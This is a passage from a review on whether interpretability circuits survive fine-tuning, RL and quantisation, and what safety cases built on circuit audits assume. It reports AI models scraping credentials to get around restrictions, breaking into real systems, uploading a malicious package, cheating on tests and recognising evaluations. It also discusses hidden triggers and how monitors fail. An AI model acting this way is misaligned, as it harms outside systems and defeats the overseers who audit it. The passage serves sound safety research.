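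### What "the same circuit" means in two models

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- Functional: the components do the same job. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in the same way.
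- Developmental: the components appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in similar layers, or at a similar share of the model's depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions in the space of weights or activity.

Trott took the idea from neuroscientists, who have to generalise across brains that never match cell for cell. Separately trained models pose the same problem, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. For each of four sizes of Pythia model, Trott examined nine training runs that started from different random weights. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens in all of them, but their positions were less consistent.

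Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which makes components easier to match between the two models. Head 9.9 in the tuned model, for example, is a modified version of head 9.9 in the base model. It is uncertain whether the head still has the same function and interacts with the same components.

Even during pretraining, the heads that carry out a circuit's steps can change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for IOI and three other tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Once the IOI circuit had formed, its algorithm stayed much the same, but different heads could carry out a given step at different times. The set of components sometimes changed considerably even late in training. A list of heads from one checkpoint could therefore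 go out of date while a description of the steps stayed accurate. The paper did not cover fine-tuning, which usually trains a model on a narrower kind of text than pretraining does.

Studies have reported that fine-tuning can strengthen the old circuit, change its connections, or leave it in place beneath a small addition that hides its effect.

### A strengthened circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the boxes task (entity binding), with seven boxes in each prompt, in Llama-7B and three models tuned from it. The base model's circuit has 72 attention heads. Prakash and colleagues ran the same 72 heads, unaltered, in each tuned model, and divided the circuit's accuracy by the full model's to get its faithfulness:

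| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. With either method, training on arithmetic improved performance on a task about boxes. After training, the original circuit's 72 heads alone outperformed the whole base model on that task, but they did not account for all of the gain. New searches in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contain the original 72.

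The heads also kept their roles. One group gathers information about the box where the prompt first mentions it. A second group, at the question, works out the box's place in the list. A third carries that position to the last word, where the Value Fetchers use it to find the object and copy it. To test whether heads carry position, Prakash and colleagues patched in their activity from a prompt whose answer was, for example, third in the list. If they do, the model should now name the third object in its own list. The groups passed the same tests in all four models.

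To locate the improvement, the team ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and a tuned model, then replaced the output of selected heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in the tuned model. They call this cross-model activation patching. Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's full accuracy, but their output already contains the tuned model's answer, including any improvement made by earlier heads. Patching the heads that carry position gives better evidence. It also improved accuracy substantially, even though Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still had to use the patched output. The two models must therefore encode position in compatible ways.

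### A rewired circuit

Llama-7B could already do the boxes task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that this favours finding an enhanced version of the old circuit, and chose mathematical tasks that the base model mostly failed. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, Pythia-1.4B started at 18.3% accuracy and reached 80.5% with LoRA and 79.2% when they trained all the weights. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG at successive checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges, and computed a change rate:

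change rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (n · S₀) × 100%

Here S₀ is the number of edges in the initial circuit, and each c is the number of edges added or deleted between one checkpoint and the next. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 200 change at every step, the rate is 20%. The same formula works for nodes, and across three tasks the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges were added and deleted mostly in the middle layers, nodes were added mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Training all the weights gave the same pattern as LoRA. The largest of three models, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed the most.

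How nodes and edges compare depends partly on how circuits are built. A node that loses nine of its ten edges is still in the circuit, so edges can change while the set of nodes stays the same. The edge change rate also includes any edges that would have differed between two searches on the same checkpoint.

A second experiment suggests that the edge changes are more than noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave LoRA extra trainable parameters in the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with adding the same number to five randomly chosen layers. Choosing layers by edge change gave higher accuracy on all five tasks, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. This supports a link between those layers and learning the task, but the experiment didn't test individual edges.

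The results of Prakash and colleagues and those of Wang, Hu and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. Both teams found that most of the old components remained. Prakash and colleagues compared heads on a task that the fine-tuning had not targeted, while Wang, Hu and colleagues compared edges on the task they were training, so the same model could easily show both patterns.

### A circuit hidden by a thin addition

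Fine-tuning can also make an ability disappear from a model's output without removing the mechanism behind it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers trained to count letters in a string. In one experiment, they pretrained a model on many examples of counting "a" and almost none of counting "b", then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a".

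The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one, and it failed on strings where this shortcut gave the wrong answer. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and worsened its performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

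They ran a related test on models that write short children's stories, fine-tuning them to stop including plot twists. After one version of this training, a classifier detected a twist in 12% of stories, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. The team then trained both kinds of model to write twists:

| Training steps | Model that had lost its twists | Control model |
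|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–81% | 81% |

The ranges cover two learning rates in the earlier fine-tuning. The faster recovery shows that something useful survived, but not that the whole original circuit did. Jain and colleagues warn that a company could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose. A circuit search could easily miss the ability underneath the wrapper, because it scores components by their effect on the output, and a hidden circuit may have no effect.

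### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

More recent studies compare base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The most detailed, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), follows one mechanism through each stage of training. Its experiments gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models, resetting eight attention heads to their cue-free activity reversed 69–92% of the errors the cue caused, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

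Those heads already existed in the base models. Most base models followed cues in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so the weakness hardly showed. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none of which contained cues. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. An auditor who tested only the base model in chat format would have missed the circuit and found no sign of the weakness in the training data.

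The last stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards a model for good answers that it generates. RL increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after RL. For cues that suggest an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61–73% of the way to the other's. In one model, swapping random sets of layers worked as well if they included a later layer that contains a head important for the answer, so swapping the middle layers is not the only way to produce this effect. Random sets that avoided all the circuit's main layers moved the behaviour by less than 30%.

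A smaller comparison also suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the ten strongest early heads in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen for being strongest after tuning. A line fitted to the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests that their effects grew by about a third.

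Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Base models from three families accepted a false one-sentence claim 65–87% of the time, and their tuned versions 22–37%. The most important heads in the base and tuned versions still overlapped by 0.60–0.82, and amplifying or suppressing them shifted the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. The top 50 edges overlapped by only 0.39–0.61. Pandere and colleagues describe the circuit as reweighted rather than rewired. Testing this with the edge overlap would require repeated searches on a single model for comparison, because such searches sometimes overlapped just as little in Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests.

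Pandere and colleagues also expect interpretability tools built on base models to work directly on their tuned versions. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) give a reason for caution in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They looked for the circuits through which an irrelevant number in the prompt influences a numerical answer, in base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within one model, circuits found with low numbers transferred well to high numbers. Small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and tuned versions, even though the important edges started from much the same layers. Because transfer within each model was good, noise in the circuit search is a less likely explanation for the weaker transfer between versions.

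*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) finds that a model's circuits for subject-verb agreement match across languages about as closely after instruction tuning as before. The tuning could still have changed the circuits themselves, if it changed them in the same way in every language.

Training models to reason at length may add more components. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after several kinds of training on mathematics. When a model learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one, about two-thirds of the heads in its old circuit stayed active and many new ones were added. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many lasting heads. GRPO, an RL algorithm, added only a few, and many of those later dropped out.

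Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because Park and colleagues searched each model using text in that model's own style of answering. Their ablations are also inconclusive. Removing the new heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-question mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

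*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that RL generally raised the average importance of a model's edges and spread it over more of them. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, had weaker and less consistent effects. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces the rise and the wider spread in all four of its trained models on every subject tested. These measurements are averages over the whole network, so they don't show whether any particular circuit survived.

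None of these experiments compares a refusal circuit before and after safety training, so an auditor has to extrapolate from results on sycophancy and similar behaviours.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantise a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. This involves no new training, but it can shift every weight slightly. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, reduced nine models to 4 bits and tested them on 22 tasks. Tasks whose pattern of head activity changed more also lost more accuracy (r = 0.38), but the correlation fell to 0.05 after they controlled for the model and the type of task. In eight of the nine models, recovering three-quarters of the lost accuracy required restoring about half the layers to 8 bits. The damage was therefore too widespread for an auditor to find by checking one circuit.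 At 8 bits, the models lost almost no accuracy.

However, accuracy is an incomplete measure of safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that, when given the start of a harmful reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continues it more often than the original does. The direction of the change depends on the model, since the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B does not show this increase and complies with fewer jailbreak prompts than its original.

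### What decides the outcome, and when to audit again

The effect of fine-tuning on a circuit seems to depend on how far the new task is from the old one. The boxes circuit recovered 97% of the model's accuracy after tuning on conversations and 88–89% after tuning on arithmetic, which had changed the model's performance much more. Jain and colleagues varied the relationship between the tasks more directly. Fine-tuning mainly amplified the model's ability to count the new letter if it had already learned to do so in pretraining, but produced a wrapper if the old ability offered only a shortcut.

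The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much a circuit will change, given the effect of training Llama-3.1-8B on 200 ordinary replies. The size of the weight update may be a better guide. Cues gained no influence during RL in only one comparison, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, and the update there was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter version. The learning rate matters because it affects the size of the update. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning at one-hundredth of the pretraining learning rate mostly left the old computation in place, while fine-tuning at one-tenth could alter it.

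Any further training should therefore trigger a new audit, even when the data are unrelated to the behaviour in question. This includes a final RL stage run after an earlier checkpoint was audited. Rerunning the old circuit is a sensible start but can't replace a new search. The 72-head boxes circuit still scored 0.88 in a model whose own circuit had 175 heads, so a high score doesn't show that the old circuit is complete. After a model is reduced to 4 bits, the version that users will receive needs at least new safety tests. The case for a full audit is weaker after 8-bit rounding, although the evidence there is about accuracy, not refusals.

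## What a safety case built on a circuit audit must assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A circuit audit could supply part of that evidence. But an auditor examines one version of a model on chosen prompts, while the safety case has to cover whatever users send to the version they receive. Applying the audit's findings to deployment therefore requires several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

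### The argument in four premises

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about drug doses, and the main danger is that the model will agree when someone suggests a wrong dose. An auditor writes 500 questions that each contain a wrong suggestion. The model answers all of them correctly, and the auditor finds a circuit that copies the dose from an attached leaflet and ignores the suggestion. The argument for safety then has four premises:

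1. On the audit prompts, this circuit explains why the model gives the right dose.
2. In deployment, the same circuit produces the model's answers to such questions.
3. No other route through the model leads it to endorse a wrong dose.
4. The hospital runs the same weights that the auditor examined.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any premise is false, the audit no longer supports the conclusion, but the model could still be safe because it might give the right dose by another mechanism.

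Research on circuits has produced findings that threaten each premise:

| Premise | What threatens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit explains the audit results | Its score depends on the method of testing | Miller and colleagues got scores from below 0% to above 100% for the IOI circuit by changing the ablation |
| The same circuit runs in deployment | New wording or instructions change what components receive | In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 selects a name using different signals when the names change places |
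| No other route produces the harm | Backup components, or abilities that training has hidden | Jain and colleagues restored a lost ability by removing 5 to 15 neurons |
| The deployed weights are the audited ones | Further training or rounding | In Gupta and colleagues' tests, training on about 200 ordinary replies exposed a weakness to misleading cues |

Some of these premises are easier to check than others. An auditor can confirm that the hospital has the audited weights by comparing two files. Better measurements can strengthen the claim that the circuit explains the audit results, and tests on realistic prompts can do the same for the claim that it persists. It is much harder to show that no other route exists, because a model that has behaved well on every prompt tried so far could still contain one.

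### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One clear example is enough to show that a mechanism is present, but to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, an auditor has to rule it out on inputs that nobody has tried. A circuit search offers little help because it misses any mechanism that is inactive on the audit prompts, just as it can miss an ability that fine-tuning has hidden. The circuit it finds can match the model perfectly on those prompts while the dangerous mechanism remains in place.

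Even a large random sample can miss rare failures. If an auditor drew 3,000 prompts at random from real use and none triggered the harmful behaviour, they could be 95% confident that it occurs on no more than about 1 prompt in 1,000. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still produce up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. Audit prompts built from templates aren't a random sample of real use, so they don't support even this limit.

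Some harmful behaviour also depends on a trigger that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. Qureshi describes a case of "conditional misalignment" in which mentioning the sea was a trigger, even in unrelated contexts. Such a model can pass standard safety tests because their writers do not know to mention the sea.

Internal evidence is therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for giving an all-clear. For example, in some episodes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in spring 2026, searched the memory of running programs for login credentials and used them to get around restrictions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. That is a reason to investigate, even if the same features are not active anywhere else. It is weaker evidence of what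 the model was doing, because a label such as "concealment" may describe only part of what activates a feature, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with neurons in BERT.

### A sketch from 2024

In 2024, Anthropic published "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components", in which Roger Grosse outlined how a company might argue that a future model would not sabotage its work. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models more dangerous than those of the time. One of the sketches relied on interpretability. It used features instead of circuits, although Grosse noted that a version based on circuits would follow similar logic:

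1. Use dictionary learning, which breaks a model's activity down into features, to find those that could indicate sabotage.
2. Sort the features by how worrying they are. A feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts.
3. Monitor the features in deployment. If those of high concern are active more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
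4. Change features artificially to test whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test.
5. Check the whole method with a contest in which one team builds a deliberately misaligned model and tries to get it past the other team's tools.

Because the features are monitored during deployment, this argument doesn't require a circuit to persist after the audit. But it still requires a version of the premise that there is no other route, namely that the model can't commit sabotage without activating a feature on the list.

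Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern in the first place. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that are active on some of the text it processes, and these features should hardly ever be active in ordinary use. Researchers would therefore have to look for them under unusual conditions, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several:

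- They could learn the features from the base model and hope that they still work after safety training.
- They could show the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly, although a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic.
- They could alter the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, but it's unclear how to apply features learned this way to the unaltered model.

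All of these approaches assume that a feature found under artificial conditions will also be active when the model causes harm on its own in deployment. This is the persistence premise applied to a detector instead of a circuit. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that such transfer is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident of it. Features of medium concern are easier to find. For example, researchers could get harmless examples of deception by having a model play a dishonest car salesman, then test whether the same feature is active when the model falsely claims that some code is secure.

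The sketch's reply acknowledged that finding features of high concern was an open problem and suggested that a combination of features might work better than a single one. A monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not.

### How much internal evidence counts in practice

A year later, Anthropic published its first case about real models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that lead to catastrophe. The team had previously written safety cases for hypothetical models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the work, the speaker recalls that working on current models changed the team's focus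 "quite dramatically", partly because they had to find out what interpretability evidence was available or likely to be available soon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoders (which find features) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity). Of these, only attribution graphs describe anything like a circuit.

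Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model builds its argument on four general claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted copy. The ratings below come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in the current way are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
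| An alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

The alignment assessment draws on interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and testing by outside organisations, so the case as a whole doesn't depend on any circuit.

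METR accepted that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether the model could have hidden them. These two ratings illustrate the difference between failing to find a mechanism and showing that there isn't one. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not specified how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, it is hard to know what a clean result rules out.

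METR had two main objections. The first was that the model might have recognised the tests, and that it still cheated on some tasks. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) published the review on March 12, along with a second review of a revised version of the report.

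A clean record in deployment can also mislead, because a serious incident can go unnoticed for months. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test in January. The incident happened before release, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use.

The premise about weights also matters in these reports. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals, but METR judged that training had changed too much for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. Most of the system card's results avoid this problem because its evaluations used the released version unless stated otherwise.

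Later reports kept much of this structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, again begins its discussion of sabotage with expectations based on earlier models and then turns to the alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview and corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. It is easy to make the same mistake with a circuit audit by treating a result about one part of a model as a claim about the entire model.

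### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its next Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic's report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, whether or not that computation is observable. Scheming within a single forward pass counts as misalignment even when the output looks harmless. This definition seems to call for evidence from inside the model, but the report's argument rests mostly on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight methods. If that is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence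 that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Anthropic also distinguishes misalignment that occurs across a broad range of inputs from misalignment that occurs only in particular contexts, and is less confident about ruling out the second kind. Research on circuits would lead us to expect this, because audit prompts are more likely to miss a computation that depends on context. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the distinction offers much reassurance, because the harm could be triggered whenever the model assigns a low probability to being tested.

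Mowshowitz also notes a problem with Anthropic's reviews of new models before internal use, which rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. A circuit audit on the same schedule would violate the assumption that the deployed weights are the audited ones.

Anthropic plans to rely more on evidence from inside its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" by the time the company's models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The policy now asks developers to make a strong argument for each type of risk, instead of using numbered levels such as ASL-4 to define what a safety case must contain.

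### When a model recognises a test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, the audited circuit may not persist in deployment, even without any deception. Any part of a prompt can affect what later components receive, including signs that the situation is artificial, such as an implausible scenario or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. If all the audit prompts contain such signs, the audit describes the circuit that runs when they are present. The model may use a different circuit in deployment, where the signs may be absent.

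A standard circuit search would probably miss this dependence, because a prompt and its corrupted twin usually look equally like tests.

The problem is worse if a model has dangerous goals, because it then has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic argues in the August report that test recognition only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them far more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters most.

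A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it has recognised a test, so researchers have looked for evidence in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic had also studied this more directly in Opus 4.6, by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in a test and then running automated audits and tests of deception and sycophancy. If good behaviour depended on recognising a test, the altered model should behave well less often. METR still recommended deeper investigation, and considered the evidence against dangerous goals weaker without a thorough analysis of how recognising a test affects behaviour.

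A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In an assessment published after the August report, Anthropic analysed cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

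Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. An auditor who tested the model on single outputs would have greatly overestimated how often it recognised a real system during the incident.

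Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When researchers replayed parts of the transcript and reminded the model to stay within the exercise, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. These experiments measured behaviour, so they can't be used to identify the components responsible, but they are strong evidence that a result from a short prompt may not apply to a long session.

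Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incident, analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. One of the tools, a natural language autoencoder, describes internal activity in ordinary sentences but can invent details. Anthropic trusted reading the model's reasoning and asking it follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with those methods.

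### Arguments that ask less of a circuit

These weaknesses weaken a safety case that depends on a circuit audit alone. An audit can still be useful alongside other evidence, if the sources don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose behavioural tests miss a dangerous tendency 20% of the time and an internal analysis misses it 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods miss it only 10% of the time. But if both fail together because the model recognises that it is being tested, they could both miss it as much as 20% of the time, in which case the internal analysis would add nothing.

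Other parts of a safety case may not need a circuit. For the risk of sabotage, Anthropic's policy suggests combining access restrictions, monitoring, evidence that the model can't cause irreversible harm unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. A circuit audit is relevant mainly to the last of these. While models are less capable, the policy allows the argument to rest heavily on what they can't do.

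Monitoring also doesn't require the audited circuit to persist, because a monitor checks what the model is doing on each real prompt. For example, a classifier could read the model's internal activity, estimate the probability that the model is doing something catastrophic, and stop the session if the estimate is too high. If a system prompt causes the model to use a different circuit, the classifier can still work as long as the danger is visible in the activity it reads.

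However, a monitor has to work in deployment, and the incidents show how it can fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour and that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But another monitor, which examined the models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

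A monitor that read internal activity would not have to trust the written reasoning, but it could make a related mistake. The 2024 sketch suggested ignoring signs of harmful intent when the model attributes the thought to a fictional character. If the monitor made a similar exception for simulations, and Mythos 5 internally represented its surroundings as simulated, the monitor might have excused an attack on real systems.

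## How to test whether a circuit carries over to deployment

An auditor can check whether the audited circuit still runs in deployment by testing it on deployment text. Researchers have tried the main steps separately, though no study appears to have combined them on a deployed model. In order, the procedure is:

1. Sample contexts from real use.
2. Extract the circuit several times in each kind of context, on fresh prompts, to measure how much the search varies.
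3. Run every circuit on every kind of context, keeping only its selected edges.
4. Compare any loss of faithfulness with a noise floor.
5. Run the same tests on a control whose mechanisms the auditor knows to be different.
6. Report the worst cases as well as the mean.

### Choosing and sorting the contexts

A context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the system prompt, earlier turns and retrieved documents. To test a hospital's model that answers questions about drug doses, an auditor would draw whole conversations from the hospital's logs. Before launch, logs from a pilot are the closest substitute.

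Real conversations complicate the search for a circuit, because comparing a prompt with a corrupted version misses the effect of anything the two share. If the two versions differ only in the suggested dose, the comparison won't show how the system prompt affects the answer. To test that, the auditor needs a second set of pairs in which the system prompt changes and the question stays the same.

The auditor also has to decide which contexts belong together. Labels such as "long conversation" may not match any difference in how the model computes its answer. DCD-Cluster, the sorting method that Rai and colleagues proposed, groups prompts by the edges they rely on:

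1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. If four edges score 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, keep the first three. Mark kept edges 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
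4. Group the prompts with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each prompt to the group with the nearest average.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Choosing the number of groups is a weak point of the method. For mixtures of different tasks, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in random data. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion, this gave seven groups, each containing only one task. Within a single task, the gap statistic produced too many groups, so they instead used the number of variants they had put in, which an auditor of real traffic wouldn't know. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a live service would have to do constantly.

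### Telling a loss from noise

If the auditor has six groups and extracts three circuits from each, running all 18 circuits on all six groups gives 108 scores. The auditor needs to test transfer in both directions because most of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs transferred in only one direction. Each test should keep only the circuit's selected edges, since restoring a component's other edges inflates the score.

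Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend combining repeated extractions by keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This gives a more stable circuit but can discard essential information. If three edges carry the same information and each of three extractions keeps a different one, each edge appears only once, so the combined circuit omits all three and loses the information. The auditor should therefore test the combined circuit as well as the individual ones.

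A measure of loss should also penalise a circuit that outperforms the model, which Rai and colleagues' shortfall does not do. One simple choice is:

loss = |1 − transferred score| − |1 − own score|

Both scores measure faithfulness in the new context, and the "own score" is for a circuit extracted there. On the prompts that mention Mary three times, the original IOI circuit scored 2.59 and the re-extracted one scored 0.79. Their distances from 1 are 1.59 and 0.21, so the loss is 1.59 − 0.21, or 1.38.

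Rai and colleagues set their noise floor by drawing 2,000 pairs of resamples from a variant's 200 test prompts and taking the 95th percentile of the differences in score. To account for randomness in the circuit search as well, an auditor could randomly pick one of the circuits extracted from that variant for each resample. If this raised the floor from 0.06 to 0.15, a loss of 0.10 would no longer count as evidence of a change. Three circuits give only a rough estimate of how much the search varies, so more would be better.

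Some contexts can't be tested this way. For boxes labelled by colour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the floor was about 122 percentage points, because faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, and the two were almost the same. Rai and colleagues excluded that combination of model and context. Auditors should report such a context as untested, because no loss could be large enough to fail the test.

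### Controls and formal tests

Even if every circuit transfers, the auditor has to show that the tests could have detected a different mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with small transformers trained on two rules. For the hospital model, a comparable control would be a copy fine-tuned to answer from a memorised table of doses instead of the leaflet. If circuits from the original transferred perfectly to this copy, the tests would be of little use.

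The auditor should also report the smallest effect the tests could detect, because a control with a large difference is easy to pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss a smaller advantage.

Controls also featured in an early attempt to make circuit evaluation formal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict statistical tests:

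- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits in Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known, passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year ("greater-than") passed none, though both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

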